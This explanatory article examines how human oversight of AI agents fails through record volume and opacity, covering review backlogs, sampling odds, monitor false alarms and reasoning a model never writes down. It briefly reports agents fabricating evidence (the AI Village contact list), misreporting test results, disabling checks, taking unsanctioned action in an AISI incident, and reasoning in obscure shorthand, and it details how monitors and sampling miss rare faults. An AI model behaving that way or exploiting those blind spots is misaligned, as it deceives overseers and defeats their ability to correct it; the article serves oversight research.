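# Loss of human oversight when AI systems produce more records than people can read or understand

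## What oversight depends on, and how it can fail when nothing is hidden

Overseeing an AI system means understanding what it is doing and using that understanding to correct, redirect or stop it. People rarely watch such a system directly, so they rely on records, meaning anything the system's work leaves behind that a person could inspect, such as transcripts, logs, messages, code changes and reports. Oversight can fail even when every record is genuine and open to inspection. There may be too many records to read, or a competent person may read one to the end and still not know what happened or why.

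Much of the concern is about AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes how an agent turns a user's broad goal into a plan and acts on it, such as by running code or editing documents, and dates the start of daily use to 2026. Unlike a chatbot's user, who reads everything the chatbot produces, an agent's user sees a finished result and usually a closing message. Most of the decisions behind that result are in a record that nobody has yet opened.

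### What an agent run leaves behind

A transcript is the record of one agent run, with its actions, the results and any written reasoning. Take an invented case, in which a retailer asks an agent to find out why the nightly sales report arrives late, and to fix it. Much shortened, the transcript might contain these entries:

| Entry | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasoning | The report may be waiting for another job; check the schedule first |
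| 2 | Action and result | Open the scheduler's log: 412 lines, in which the currency import ends at 2:40 and the report starts at 2:00 |
| 3 | Reasoning | The report starts before the exchange rates arrive, then keeps retrying |
| 4 | Action and result | Move the report's start time to 3:00: file saved |
| 5 | Action and result | Run the report once as a test: finished in four minutes, three warnings |
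| 6 | Closing message | Fixed; the report now starts after the currency import |

The reasoning entries make up the chain of thought, the text a model writes before or between its actions. Language models read and write in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The 412 log lines alone would come to several thousand tokens. The run also leaves traces outside the transcript, such as the edited schedule file and the scheduler's log. None of this is secret, but a user who reads only the closing message won't learn about the three warnings.

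People use such records at different times. In live monitoring, a person or a monitor (a program, often a language model, that reads records and flags some for attention) follows the run while there is still time to stop it. In a periodic audit, people examine a batch of past runs or test a model to look for recurring faults. In an investigation, people start from a known incident and work backwards. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues divide oversight in nearly the same way in *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), but their audits take place before a model's release. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) classes review as retrospective even when the system is still running, because review concerns past actions and does not change current outputs.

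What people need from records depends on when they use them. Live monitoring is useless if the records arrive an hour late. An auditor can wait but needs a representative sample, and an investigator needs records that someone kept before anyone knew they would matter. AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, has had to run such an investigation on its own work. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the first sign was unusual data transfers that its security team detected leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine test of cyber capabilities. The team then found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations.

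### Five steps from an event to a correction

Five things have to happen before a record leads to a correction:

1. Something records the event.
2. A person or a program selects the record for attention.
3. Someone reads it.
4. The reader understands it.
5. Someone can act on what the reader has understood.

Other accounts of oversight contain most of these conditions. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer needs adequate evidence, enough time to weigh it, permission to intervene and a way to change what happens next. Without these, approval is little more than a formality. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight as monitoring and intervening, and an overseer can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise a problem and have the power to act on it. Neither account treats selection as a separate condition, but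 it becomes one when there are more records than reviewers have time to read.

Because each step depends on the one before, losses multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company records every run and selects 5% of runs at random. Reviewers properly read 80% of those, understand 70% of what they read, and can still act in 90% of the cases they understand. They have about a 2.5% chance of correcting any given error (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9). Perfect understanding would raise this only to 3.6%, and no improvement after the selection step could raise it above 5%. A monitor that picks out suspicious runs can do better than random selection if it recognises the runs that contain errors.

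Oversight depends heavily on the human steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied primarily on human evaluation. But having a person in the process does not guarantee that they read anything. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) recounts documented cases of AI-assisted targeting in armed conflict where officers approved a system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds. They mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic, and neither examined nor understood how the system classified people. The process failed at the third step even though a named person was involved in every decision.

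People who do look can still fail to understand. In a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent (also cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*), participants felt confident while missing silent defects. They had run generic checks but had not generated the evidence needed to diagnose the fault. The study was small, but it suggests that a reviewer's sense of having understood is a poor test of whether the fourth step has succeeded.

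*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work against agents that operate at superhuman speed, and that some actions may be impossible to reverse. If the retailer's agent sends wrong orders to suppliers at 3:05, an employee who fully understands the transcript at nine o'clock is too late to stop them, but could still prevent a repeat. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's AI-generated report, from systemic oversight, in which a designer watches many cases and eventually retrains the system. They add a compliance layer, in which an officer enforces legal or contractual duties.

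### Concealment, scale and opacity

The same retailer can lose oversight for different reasons. One is concealment, the deliberate hiding or falsifying of evidence, as when an agent reports that a test passed but never ran it.

Oversight can fail simply because there are too many records to read, even when no agent hides anything. Suppose the retailer now runs 5,000 agents a night, and one transcript plainly records that the agent switched off the check for duplicate orders. Any employee in the sales department would understand that entry immediately, but nobody opens the transcript.

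In a case of opacity, an employee reads every entry in the transcript. The agent changed a value in the demand forecast from 0.70 to 0.62 and noted that the new value fitted better with the others. This change altered the forecasts for 900 products. The entry is true and complete, but the employee, who knows the business well, still cannot tell why 0.62 is better than 0.70 or what else will change as a result.

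A remedy for one failure may do nothing for another, or make it worse. More logging gives investigators better evidence for uncovering concealment, but it also adds to what reviewers have to read. Ten more reviewers would probably catch the disabled check, but they might understand 0.62 no better than one reviewer would.

When oversight fails because of scale, the overseers themselves can also easily miss it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "oversight saturation" for the condition in which agents act faster and in greater numbers than their overseers can follow, and warns that it can exist long before any specific failure. Approvals still arrive on time, so the records of a team that can't keep up may look much like those of a careful team.

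### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines three terms that help describe the shortfall in oversight. The paper is about AI systems that carry out AI research and development, but the terms also suit other agent work. Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, which includes expertise, human labour and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is demand minus the oversight that people actually achieve.

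Capacity is deliberately left out of that subtraction because an organisation may have the capacity for oversight and still not use it, through negligence or to save money. Suppose, measuring in reviewer-hours, that a week's transcripts need 250 hours of reading, and the responsible team has 60 hours available but spends only 40. The gap is 210 hours, rather than the 190 that subtracting capacity would give. Chan and colleagues concentrate on what would raise or lower the demand for oversight rather than fixing an absolute level, since different actors will trade safety against cost and research speed differently.

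Automation could narrow the gap in several ways. The most relevant is that AI work can leave fuller records than human work, since much of a human researcher's thinking is never written down. AI systems generate extensive logs, chains of thought and activations (the numbers a model computes internally), and Chan and colleagues argue that these make AI work more transparent and auditable than equivalent human work. It is also feasible to monitor agents continuously, which few people would accept for themselves. Researchers who hand over routine coding to AI could spend the time on oversight, although they might equally spend it on making models more capable. AI could also help build cheaper or better oversight tools, and more capable systems might make fewer errors, which would reduce the need for oversight.

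Automation would widen the gap in other ways. Results may become harder to understand, for example because they use novel mathematics, and companies may employ fewer researchers to examine them. The remaining researchers could lose the detailed knowledge of a codebase that lets them spot errors, or could grow careless under time pressure. The need for oversight could also rise. Automated researchers produce experiments, code and decisions faster, and some of this work may be more error-prone than human work. Faster progress would also raise the stakes of each decision.

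Chan and colleagues thus count rich records as adding to oversight capacity and large volume as adding to oversight demand, but the same runs produce both. Having a complete transcript of every run is an advantage over human work when an investigator already knows which run to open. If a team has to find the bad run among 5,000, the advantage depends on its tools for choosing which transcripts to read.

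An organisation also cannot tell from a system's accuracy how much human review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one required 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%, so the first needed about a third more.

### From scalable oversight to loss of oversight

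Scalable oversight is the field of research on supervising AI work that people cannot fully check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) traces the field's definition to 2016, when Dario Amodei and coauthors asked how developers could make good use of limited human oversight in training AI models to behave as intended. That definition focuses on the scarcity of human attention. A 2022 definition by Samuel Bowman and coauthors focuses on skill, because the systems being supervised may outperform people at most of what a task requires. The field therefore covered both the quantity of work and its difficulty before agents came into wide use. Even so, Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, and of no literature on scaling human oversight to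 large volumes of AI output.

*Loss of Oversight* examines how well people can audit, monitor and investigate AI systems now, and what might make this harder. Its scope is more modest than that of scalable oversight research, which aims to find methods robust enough for training superhuman systems. Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-governmental organisations and academia, and reviewed the literature.

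Their central argument is that oversight currently depends on properties that AI systems may not keep. Today's models often reason in text that people can read, and they also store memories and communicate with other systems in text. The executive summary that Taylor posted describes the chain of thought as the most informative signal for monitoring, and as under significant pressure. Future systems might reason entirely within their internal state or keep memories in formats that people cannot read. Overseers could then monitor only actions, which works when a harmful action is plainly incriminating. This helps less with an entry like the retailer's 0.62, where the reader can see the action but not the reason for it. Methods that examine a model's internal representations might eventually provide the missing information, but according to the report they are still too immature.

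The report identifies more than twenty such pathways. Its ratings are judgements, and "likely" means a 55–75% chance that a problem reaches the stated severity before AI research and development is fully automated. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that current methods still largely work, and that experts disagree over whether hidden reasoning will replace readable text. Many of the relevant properties are not tracked, so some loss could go unnoticed. Later testing supports part of the forecast. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring effective were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

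Scale gets much less attention. The executive summary lists greater autonomy, more complex environments and harder tasks as pressures on oversight, but does not discuss how many records each reviewer faces. Taylor comes closest in a personal note, which lists logging, incident response and identifying diffuse patterns among the neglected areas. The emphasis is understandable in work on monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing by examining its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability is a property of the system, so even a highly monitorable agent can still run 5,000 times a night without anyone checking what it did.

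### The case for volume first

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues argued instead that the growing volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work that experts cannot understand. On this view, problems like the disabled duplicate check would arise sooner than problems like the unexplained 0.62.

Their evidence comes partly from AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if staff cannot review code as quickly as its Claude models generate it. Anthropic also reported that as of August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of this requires the person to understand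 the result. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote of barely looking at raw code anymore. The paper also presents data on thinning code review in open-source projects, and Bodkin and colleagues propose audits of human understanding.

This evidence shows that people at leading companies are reading less of what AI systems write. It is weaker on which came first, too much work to read or work too hard to understand. Selsam describes researchers losing both "the ability and the will" to take ownership of model-driven work, and a loss of ability is already a problem of understanding. Volume may well cause this loss, since people who stop reading code also lose the familiarity they need to understand it, an effect that Chan and colleagues also anticipate. Work that is hard to understand also adds to the backlog because it takes longer to read. A team with 40 hours a week can read 240 transcripts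 if each takes ten minutes, but only 40 if each takes an hour.

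## How volume reduces what people can check: backlog, sampling and false alarms

The retailer's 5,000 nightly runs produce 35,000 transcripts a week. If each transcript takes ten minutes to read, a team with 40 hours a week can read at most 240, leaving more than 99% unread. The team can read a random sample or use a monitor to select which transcripts to read. Both methods help, but neither works well for very rare events.

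### Coverage and backlog

If records arrive at a rate *a* and reviewers clear them at a rate *b*, coverage, the share of records that a person has examined, can be at most *b*/*a*. When *a* exceeds *b*, the backlog grows by *a* − *b* per unit of time. The retailer's coverage is therefore at most 240/35,000, or about 0.7%, and its backlog grows by 34,760 transcripts a week. If the team read strictly in order of arrival, after a year it would have reached the transcripts from the third night. Reading the newest first would keep the team up to date but leave the older transcripts permanently unread.

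The retailer would need about 146 full-time reviewers to read everything. Few companies would pay for that, since they use agents largely to save labour. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that even where effective oversight is possible, its cost can undermine the main attraction of agents, which is that they work on their own.

Delays also build up before a team is overloaded, because records arrive unevenly. In the simplest standard model of a queue, with random arrivals and a single reviewer whose reading times vary, the average time from a record's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(*b* − *a*), where *a* is the rate at which records arrive and *b* is the rate at which the reviewer can clear them. If a reviewer can clear 100 short records in an eight-hour day and 50 arrive, the average is about ten minutes. With 95 arrivals a day it is over an hour and a half, and with 99 it is a full working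 day. A team that has to stop agents in time therefore needs substantial spare capacity, which is easy to mistake for overstaffing.

An organisation needs to measure both how fast records arrive and how fast people review them to know what share gets checked. Arrivals are easy to count. For review, Chan and colleagues recommend that AI companies track how researchers divide their time, which they list among the easier measures to start with. They also suggest assessing how well past oversight worked, which they expect to take the most effort.

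### From tokens to reading time

Transcripts vary greatly in length, so token counts measure reading work better than transcript counts. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, analysed 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take about 52 hours to read at that speed, more than a working week.

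This conversion is rough because much of a transcript isn't ordinary prose. Brysbaert found that people read fiction at 260 words a minute and non-fiction at 238, a difference he could predict from word length, so file paths and variable names probably slow readers down further. People can skim repetitive log lines, but they may miss the one that differs. At 238 words a minute, a person reads about 3,200 tokens in ten minutes. The 412-line scheduler log in the retailer's sales-report case could be that long by itself, so ten minutes per transcript is an optimistic assumption.

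### How fast output is growing

The code-hosting platform GitHub counts commits, which are saved sets of changes to a software project. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* puts that year's total at 986 million, or about 19 million a week. By early April 2026 the figure was 275 million a week, according to a statement by GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, reproduced in Willison (2026). At that pace the 2026 total would be 14 billion, and Daigle expected growth to speed up.

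Commit counts probably exaggerate the growth in work that needs review. Daigle also said that use of GitHub Actions, which automatically builds and tests code, rose from 1 billion minutes a week in 2025 to 2.1 billion in the week of the statement, which was not yet over. That use roughly doubled while commits rose fourteenfold, perhaps because many of the new commits are small or belong to projects without automatic tests. Agents also don't write all of the commits. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) attributes 4.5% of public commits, or 2.6 million a week, to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

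The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and The Next Web reports that human review has already become the constraint. Anthropic describes this as a case of Amdahl's law, in which the slower parts of a process limit how much it gains from speeding up the others. An engineer who used to spend five hours a week reviewing code would need 40 hours to review eight times as much with the same care. Few engineers can spend their whole week on review, so they have to read faster, read less or pass some of the reading to a machine.

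Google publishes some of the broadest figures on AI use. Its *I/O 2026* (2026) reports a company total of more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, up from roughly 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion in May 2024. A narrower count, limited to the interfaces through which other software calls Google's own models, was about 22 billion tokens a minute in July, according to Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. By late October it was nearly 32 billion, up from 7 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

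Reading 32 billion tokens a minute would take about 100 million people working day and night. No one needs to read it all, because the count presumably includes text that users feed into the models, and much of the rest needs no review. The growth rate is more useful than the total. If a company's agent records had grown as fast as this traffic, it would have needed about four and a half times as many reviewers after a year to check the same share of them.

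### Why interacting agents add more than their number

When agents hand work to one another, reviewers have to check the handovers as well as the work, and the number of possible channels between agents grows faster than the number of agents. If every agent can message every other, *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 channels, so ten agents have 45 and a hundred have 4,950. This is the upper limit, and a hundred agents need only 99 channels if all messages go through one of them. Agents can also start other agents. If the retailer's agent starts five helpers and each of these starts five more, a single request produces 31 transcripts.

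A reviewer often can't assess those 31 transcripts separately. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, says that when several agents share a task, there may be no single record that shows everything that happened. It cites a study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination, for example because one agent withheld information or failed to ask for clarification. A reviewer may have to compare two transcripts to see such a fault. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the details are dense, accumulate quickly and are held in components that can change or disappear, so some may be gone before anyone compares them.

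The Australian framework gives an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one invented a contact list of 93 people. Another, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them that the list did not exist. Anyone who read only one of the later transcripts would have seen an agent reasonably looking for a document that appeared in the shared folder.

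Activity like this can lead to oversight saturation, and the framework warns that fatigue and misplaced trust then weaken scrutiny. It recommends that organisations set a maximum review load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. They should also track how long approvals wait, how long reviewers spend on each item and how often they overrule an agent. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers, which lowers *a* or raises *b* in the formulas above.

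The framework also proposes planting known errors among the approvals to see how many the reviewers catch. Without such a test, an organisation can easily overestimate *b*. Suppose a team speeds up from 6 approvals an hour to 60, while the share of planted errors it catches falls from 80% to 8%. Its clearing rate appears to have risen tenfold, but if errors are equally common in both periods, the team catches the same number per hour as before while approving ten times as many items.

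### What a random sample finds

A team that can read only a small fraction of its records could choose which ones to read at random. If a share *p* of all the records contains a certain fault, the probability that *n* randomly chosen records are all free of it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the team must read enough records to bring that probability down to 5%. When *p* is small, this takes about 3/*p* records, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

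| Frequency of the fault | Chance that 240 random reads include it | Reads needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 21% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | About 300,000 |

At ten minutes each, the 300,000 reads in the last row would take the retailer's team 24 years. The table's figures also hold only if reviewers recognise the fault in every faulty record they read. If they recognise it only half the time, they need twice as many reads.

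Random sampling works well for common faults. If 5% of runs give customers a wrong delivery date, a week's sample will contain about twelve examples, enough to place the true rate between roughly 2% and 8%. The estimate would be about as precise if the archive held 35 million transcripts instead of 35,000. Once an engineer fixes the cause, the fix protects all later runs, including those nobody reads.

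If an event happens only once, the chance of finding it by reading transcripts at random equals the coverage, which is 0.7% for the retailer. If the team reads 240 transcripts and finds no faults, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1.25% of runs are faulty, so there could still be more than 400 faulty runs a week.

Patterns that span several records are even harder to catch. Suppose one agent raises a supplier's spending limit, and another uses the new limit that evening to place an order far larger than the retailer needs. Each transcript looks reasonable, and a reviewer would have to see both to notice the problem. If the team randomly samples 0.7% of transcripts, the chance of drawing both is 0.7% of 0.7%, or about 1 in 20,000. The team could do better by sampling whole chains of work and reading every transcript in each, but only if it already knows which transcripts belong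 together.

Reviewers can sample risky records more heavily than others. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) uses network security as its model, where companies learned to log perhaps one data packet in every thousand and to watch the riskiest systems more closely. Suppose 500 of the retailer's 35,000 weekly runs can send money or orders to outsiders. If the team spends 200 of its 240 reads on those runs, it covers 40% of them and about 0.1% of the others. This works well as long as the retailer has judged the risks correctly, but the team would miss a dangerous change in a run classed as routine.

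Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies should also record less detail, because a bank using agents to take on new clients could not afford to keep and process every reasoning step and tool call. This makes sense for live monitoring, but it makes investigating an incident harder, because investigators can go back to a transcript that nobody read at the time but can't recover a reasoning step that the bank never logged.

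### False alarms when bad cases are rare

A monitor can read every transcript and pass on only the suspicious ones, so it avoids the main weakness of random sampling. Suppose that an archive holds 10 million transcripts, of which 10 are bad. The monitor has 99% recall, meaning that it flags 99% of the bad transcripts, and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it also flags one harmless transcript in a thousand. On average the results would be:

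| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless transcripts | 10,000 | 9,989,990 | 9,999,990 |

Reviewers get about 10,000 false alarms along with the ten or so real ones. At five minutes each, the false alarms take 833 hours, or about 21 weeks of one person's full-time work. The monitor is still very useful, because reading the whole archive at the same pace would take over 800,000 hours, and a random sample of 10,000 transcripts would probably contain none of the bad ones. But only about one alarm in a thousand is real, so a reviewer who has dismissed several hundred in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be real.

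Precision is the share of alarms that are real. If *π* is the share of transcripts that are bad, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

When *π* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is tiny too. Raising recall from 99% to 100% barely changes the precision. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

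This is the base-rate problem, which computer security researchers encountered long before AI agents. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) introduces it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber the real cases.

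Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users, which produces a million audit records a day and suffers about two attempted intrusions. Each intrusion leaves traces in about ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, only 66% of its alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson thought nobody would then care when the alarm went off. Axelsson relied on research on operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had yet run such experiments in intrusion detection. Those studies suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false.

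Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more audit data while intrusions were unlikely to increase at the same rate. Security teams today do seem overloaded. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of security operations centre staff experience burnout. They expect people who review AI agents to also need knowledge of the field the agent works in. When a monitor flags a bank's agent for turning a client away, a reviewer has to decide whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory, which may well take longer than five minutes.

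Test results can hide the problem, because test sets usually contain far more bad cases than real traffic does. In a test where half the transcripts are bad, the monitor in the example above would have a precision of 99.9%, compared with 0.1% in the archive. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore warns that benchmark scores that depend on precision are a poor guide to performance in use. It recommends setting a monitor's permitted false-positive rate according to how much people can review. It cites as a precedent a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, which allowed 2% of agent runs to go to human review. For 10 million transcripts, even 2% would mean 200,000 reviews, which would take nearly 17,000 hours at five minutes each.

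Some monitors cannot meet a strict limit on false alarms. If a monitor scores transcripts from 1 to 10 and gives the top score to 0.1% of the harmless ones, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that share of harmless transcripts. The benchmark paper calls this a saturation floor. The retailer's team could check 480 alarms in a 40-hour week. If 10,000 alarms all had the same top score, the team would have to pick 480 at random, with less than an even chance of including any of the ten bad transcripts.

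False alarms make up a smaller share of all alarms when faults are more common. If one transcript in a thousand were bad, the same monitor would produce about as many real alarms as false ones. Reviewers may also be able to dismiss many false alarms at once when those alarms share a cause, such as a harmless command that looks dangerous.

A second check can help with the rare cases too. If another monitor examines the 10,000 false alarms and wrongly keeps 1% of them, about 100 remain, which a person could clear in a day or so. But this works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. If the second repeats half of the first one's errors, about 5,000 false alarms remain.

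### How lawyers and auditors handle large archives

Lawyers and auditors have worked for decades with archives that nobody can read in full. In the discovery stage of a lawsuit, each side must hand over documents relevant to the case, and a large company may have to search millions of emails. Lawyers often label some documents by hand and have software rank the rest by likely relevance. The team reads down the ranking until few relevant documents turn up, then checks a random sample of the unread documents to estimate what it has missed, a step called an elusion test.

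Suppose a team finds 18,000 relevant documents and sets aside a million others. It samples 1,500 of the million and finds three that are relevant, which suggests that it missed about 2,000 and found 90% of the total. Because the sample contained only three, the true percentage could be anywhere from about 75% to 98%. Even so, an estimate like this is much better than lawyers' impressions of how much they have found. In a 1985 study, David Blair and M. E. Maron tested a search system on about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found only about 20%.

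An elusion test would not help much if only ten transcripts in ten million were bad. A sample of 1,500 unflagged transcripts would almost certainly contain no bad ones, whether the monitor had caught all ten or none. This weakness is tolerable in legal discovery because the law generally requires a reasonable search, in proportion to the case, and allows for some documents to be missed.

Financial auditors also decide in advance how much error to accept. One of their standard methods, monetary-unit sampling, selects individual units of currency instead of invoices, so an invoice for €100,000 is a thousand times as likely to be selected as one for €100. Suppose a company's accounts show that customers owe it €100 million, and the auditor can tolerate an error of €2 million. If the auditor expects no errors and wants 95% confidence, the sample size is 3 × 100/2, or 150 units. This is the same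 calculation as 3/*p*, with *p* equal to 2% because €2 million is 2% of the total. Any invoice larger than about €670,000 is certain to be in the sample.

The retailer could use this method to choose transcripts according to the value of the orders each agent placed, which would make it much more likely to notice an unusually large mistaken order. But while an invoice shows its value, the consequences of an agent's action often appear only later, in other records. The agent that switched off the check for duplicate orders placed no orders, so a sample weighted by order value would never include its transcript.

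## Why a complete record can still be impossible to interpret

If the retailer ran one agent a week instead of 5,000 a night, the employee who puzzled over the change from 0.70 to 0.62 would have a whole week to study one transcript, and might still not know why the agent chose the new value. Better sampling or a more precise monitor would help someone find the transcript sooner, but would not help them understand it.

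### Two accounts of opacity

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three reasons people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its results. A company or government may keep the workings secret, or the people concerned may lack the technical skill to read them. The third reason applies even to experts with full access. Machine-learning systems work with very large numbers of values at once, and people do not reason that way.

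One of Burrell's examples is a spam filter. People recognise a scam email by its genre, such as a message from a stranger with a fortune to share. The filter doesn't use the order of the words. It gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. An engineer can print a complete and correct list of the weights, but it won't contain the kind of reason a person would give.

Each kind of opacity needs its own remedy. A contract can require a supplier to hand over its agents' transcripts, and the retailer can hire a statistician to read entries that the sales department can't understand. The statistician might see at once why 0.62 fits better, which would mean the employee lacked only skill. If the statistician can't explain it either, neither disclosure nor hiring will help much. The entry looks the same to the employee in both cases, so the retailer has to ask an expert which it is.

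Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gives a more formal definition, developed for scientific simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, roughly those that bear on whether the result is justified. It is essentially opaque if human limits prevent the person from ever knowing them all. Humphreys regards most processes in computational science as essentially opaque because they are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow.

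Whether a record is opaque depends on which elements count as relevant. Humphreys points out that one mathematician may treat a step in a proof as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to include. Someone reviewing an agent's work doesn't need to follow every multiplication, only whatever could change the decision to approve, correct or stop the work. By this standard, many baffling transcripts are only temporarily opaque, because the reviewer could understand them after an hour with the right colleague.

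Recording more of a process doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce "a mountain of computer tape" in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature, because these are properties of the water as a whole. A reader could know every entry and still not understand the water, so a definition based on knowing the elements covers only part of the problem. Readers also need concepts that describe the whole, and Humphreys notes that scientists have to introduce new concepts to describe the patterns some simulations produce.

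### What makes agent records opaque

The most ordinary cause is missing context. Suppose an agent writes "restored the earlier threshold, as agreed" and edits a settings file. The agreement is in a month-old chat between two managers, and the earlier threshold was in a version of the file that no longer exists. The transcript records everything the agent did, but a reviewer also needs the chat and the old version of the file to judge whether the change was right. This kind of problem is the easiest to fix, provided that someone kept the other material.

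Agents can also develop a private shorthand during a long task, inventing labels for things they mention often. An agent may later write "apply fix B to the late group, skip the doubles". The definitions may be 600 entries earlier or in another agent's notes, or the agent may never have written them down. Shorthand is harder to notice when it consists of ordinary words. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model used words such as "illusions" and "vantage" in its reasoning in ways that were hard to understand. A reader of one transcript can't tell whether such words have a stable meaning for the model or none at all.

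Sometimes the explanation is spread over many runs. Suppose that in January one of the retailer's agents leaves returned goods out of the sales figures because they distort the totals. In March another shortens the sales history from three years to one to save computing time. In June a third refits the forecast to the data it finds and gets 0.62. Each agent's transcript includes a sensible reason for its own step, but the new value results from all three steps, and the third agent may have had no information about the first two. Investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had to work out what hundreds of agents had done together.

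Large scientific teams have a similar difficulty because, as Humphreys acknowledges, they divide work so that no one member understands all of it. But someone on the team can usually explain each part, whereas the agent that finished its run in January may have left only its transcript and the changed figures.

### Reasoning that a model never writes down

A transcript can also lack the reason for an action because the model worked out that reason without writing anything down. How much a model can work out this way depends partly on how it is built. A standard language model produces each token by passing numbers through a fixed series of layers. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous one, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can complete. To go further, it has to write an intermediate result as text and read it back. In a simplified case where each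 layer performs one step, a model with 60 layers could complete at most 60 of these steps before it had to write down a result.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this argument using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as a chain of thought. They calculated upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models and found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, probably have less depth than models that use all of it. A trained model may use much less depth than its design allows.

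Transcripts are informative mainly because AI systems need to write things down. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose contributors came from several AI companies and research institutes, warned that this source of information could be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested how much four open models, with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), rely on written reasoning to solve mathematics problems. Erasing the chain of thought lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its tokens did as much damage as erasing it, even though the correct answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled texts. The models evidently used the text as reasoning and depended on its order. Larger models solved more problems without written reasoning, but the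 share they could solve only with it stayed about the same.

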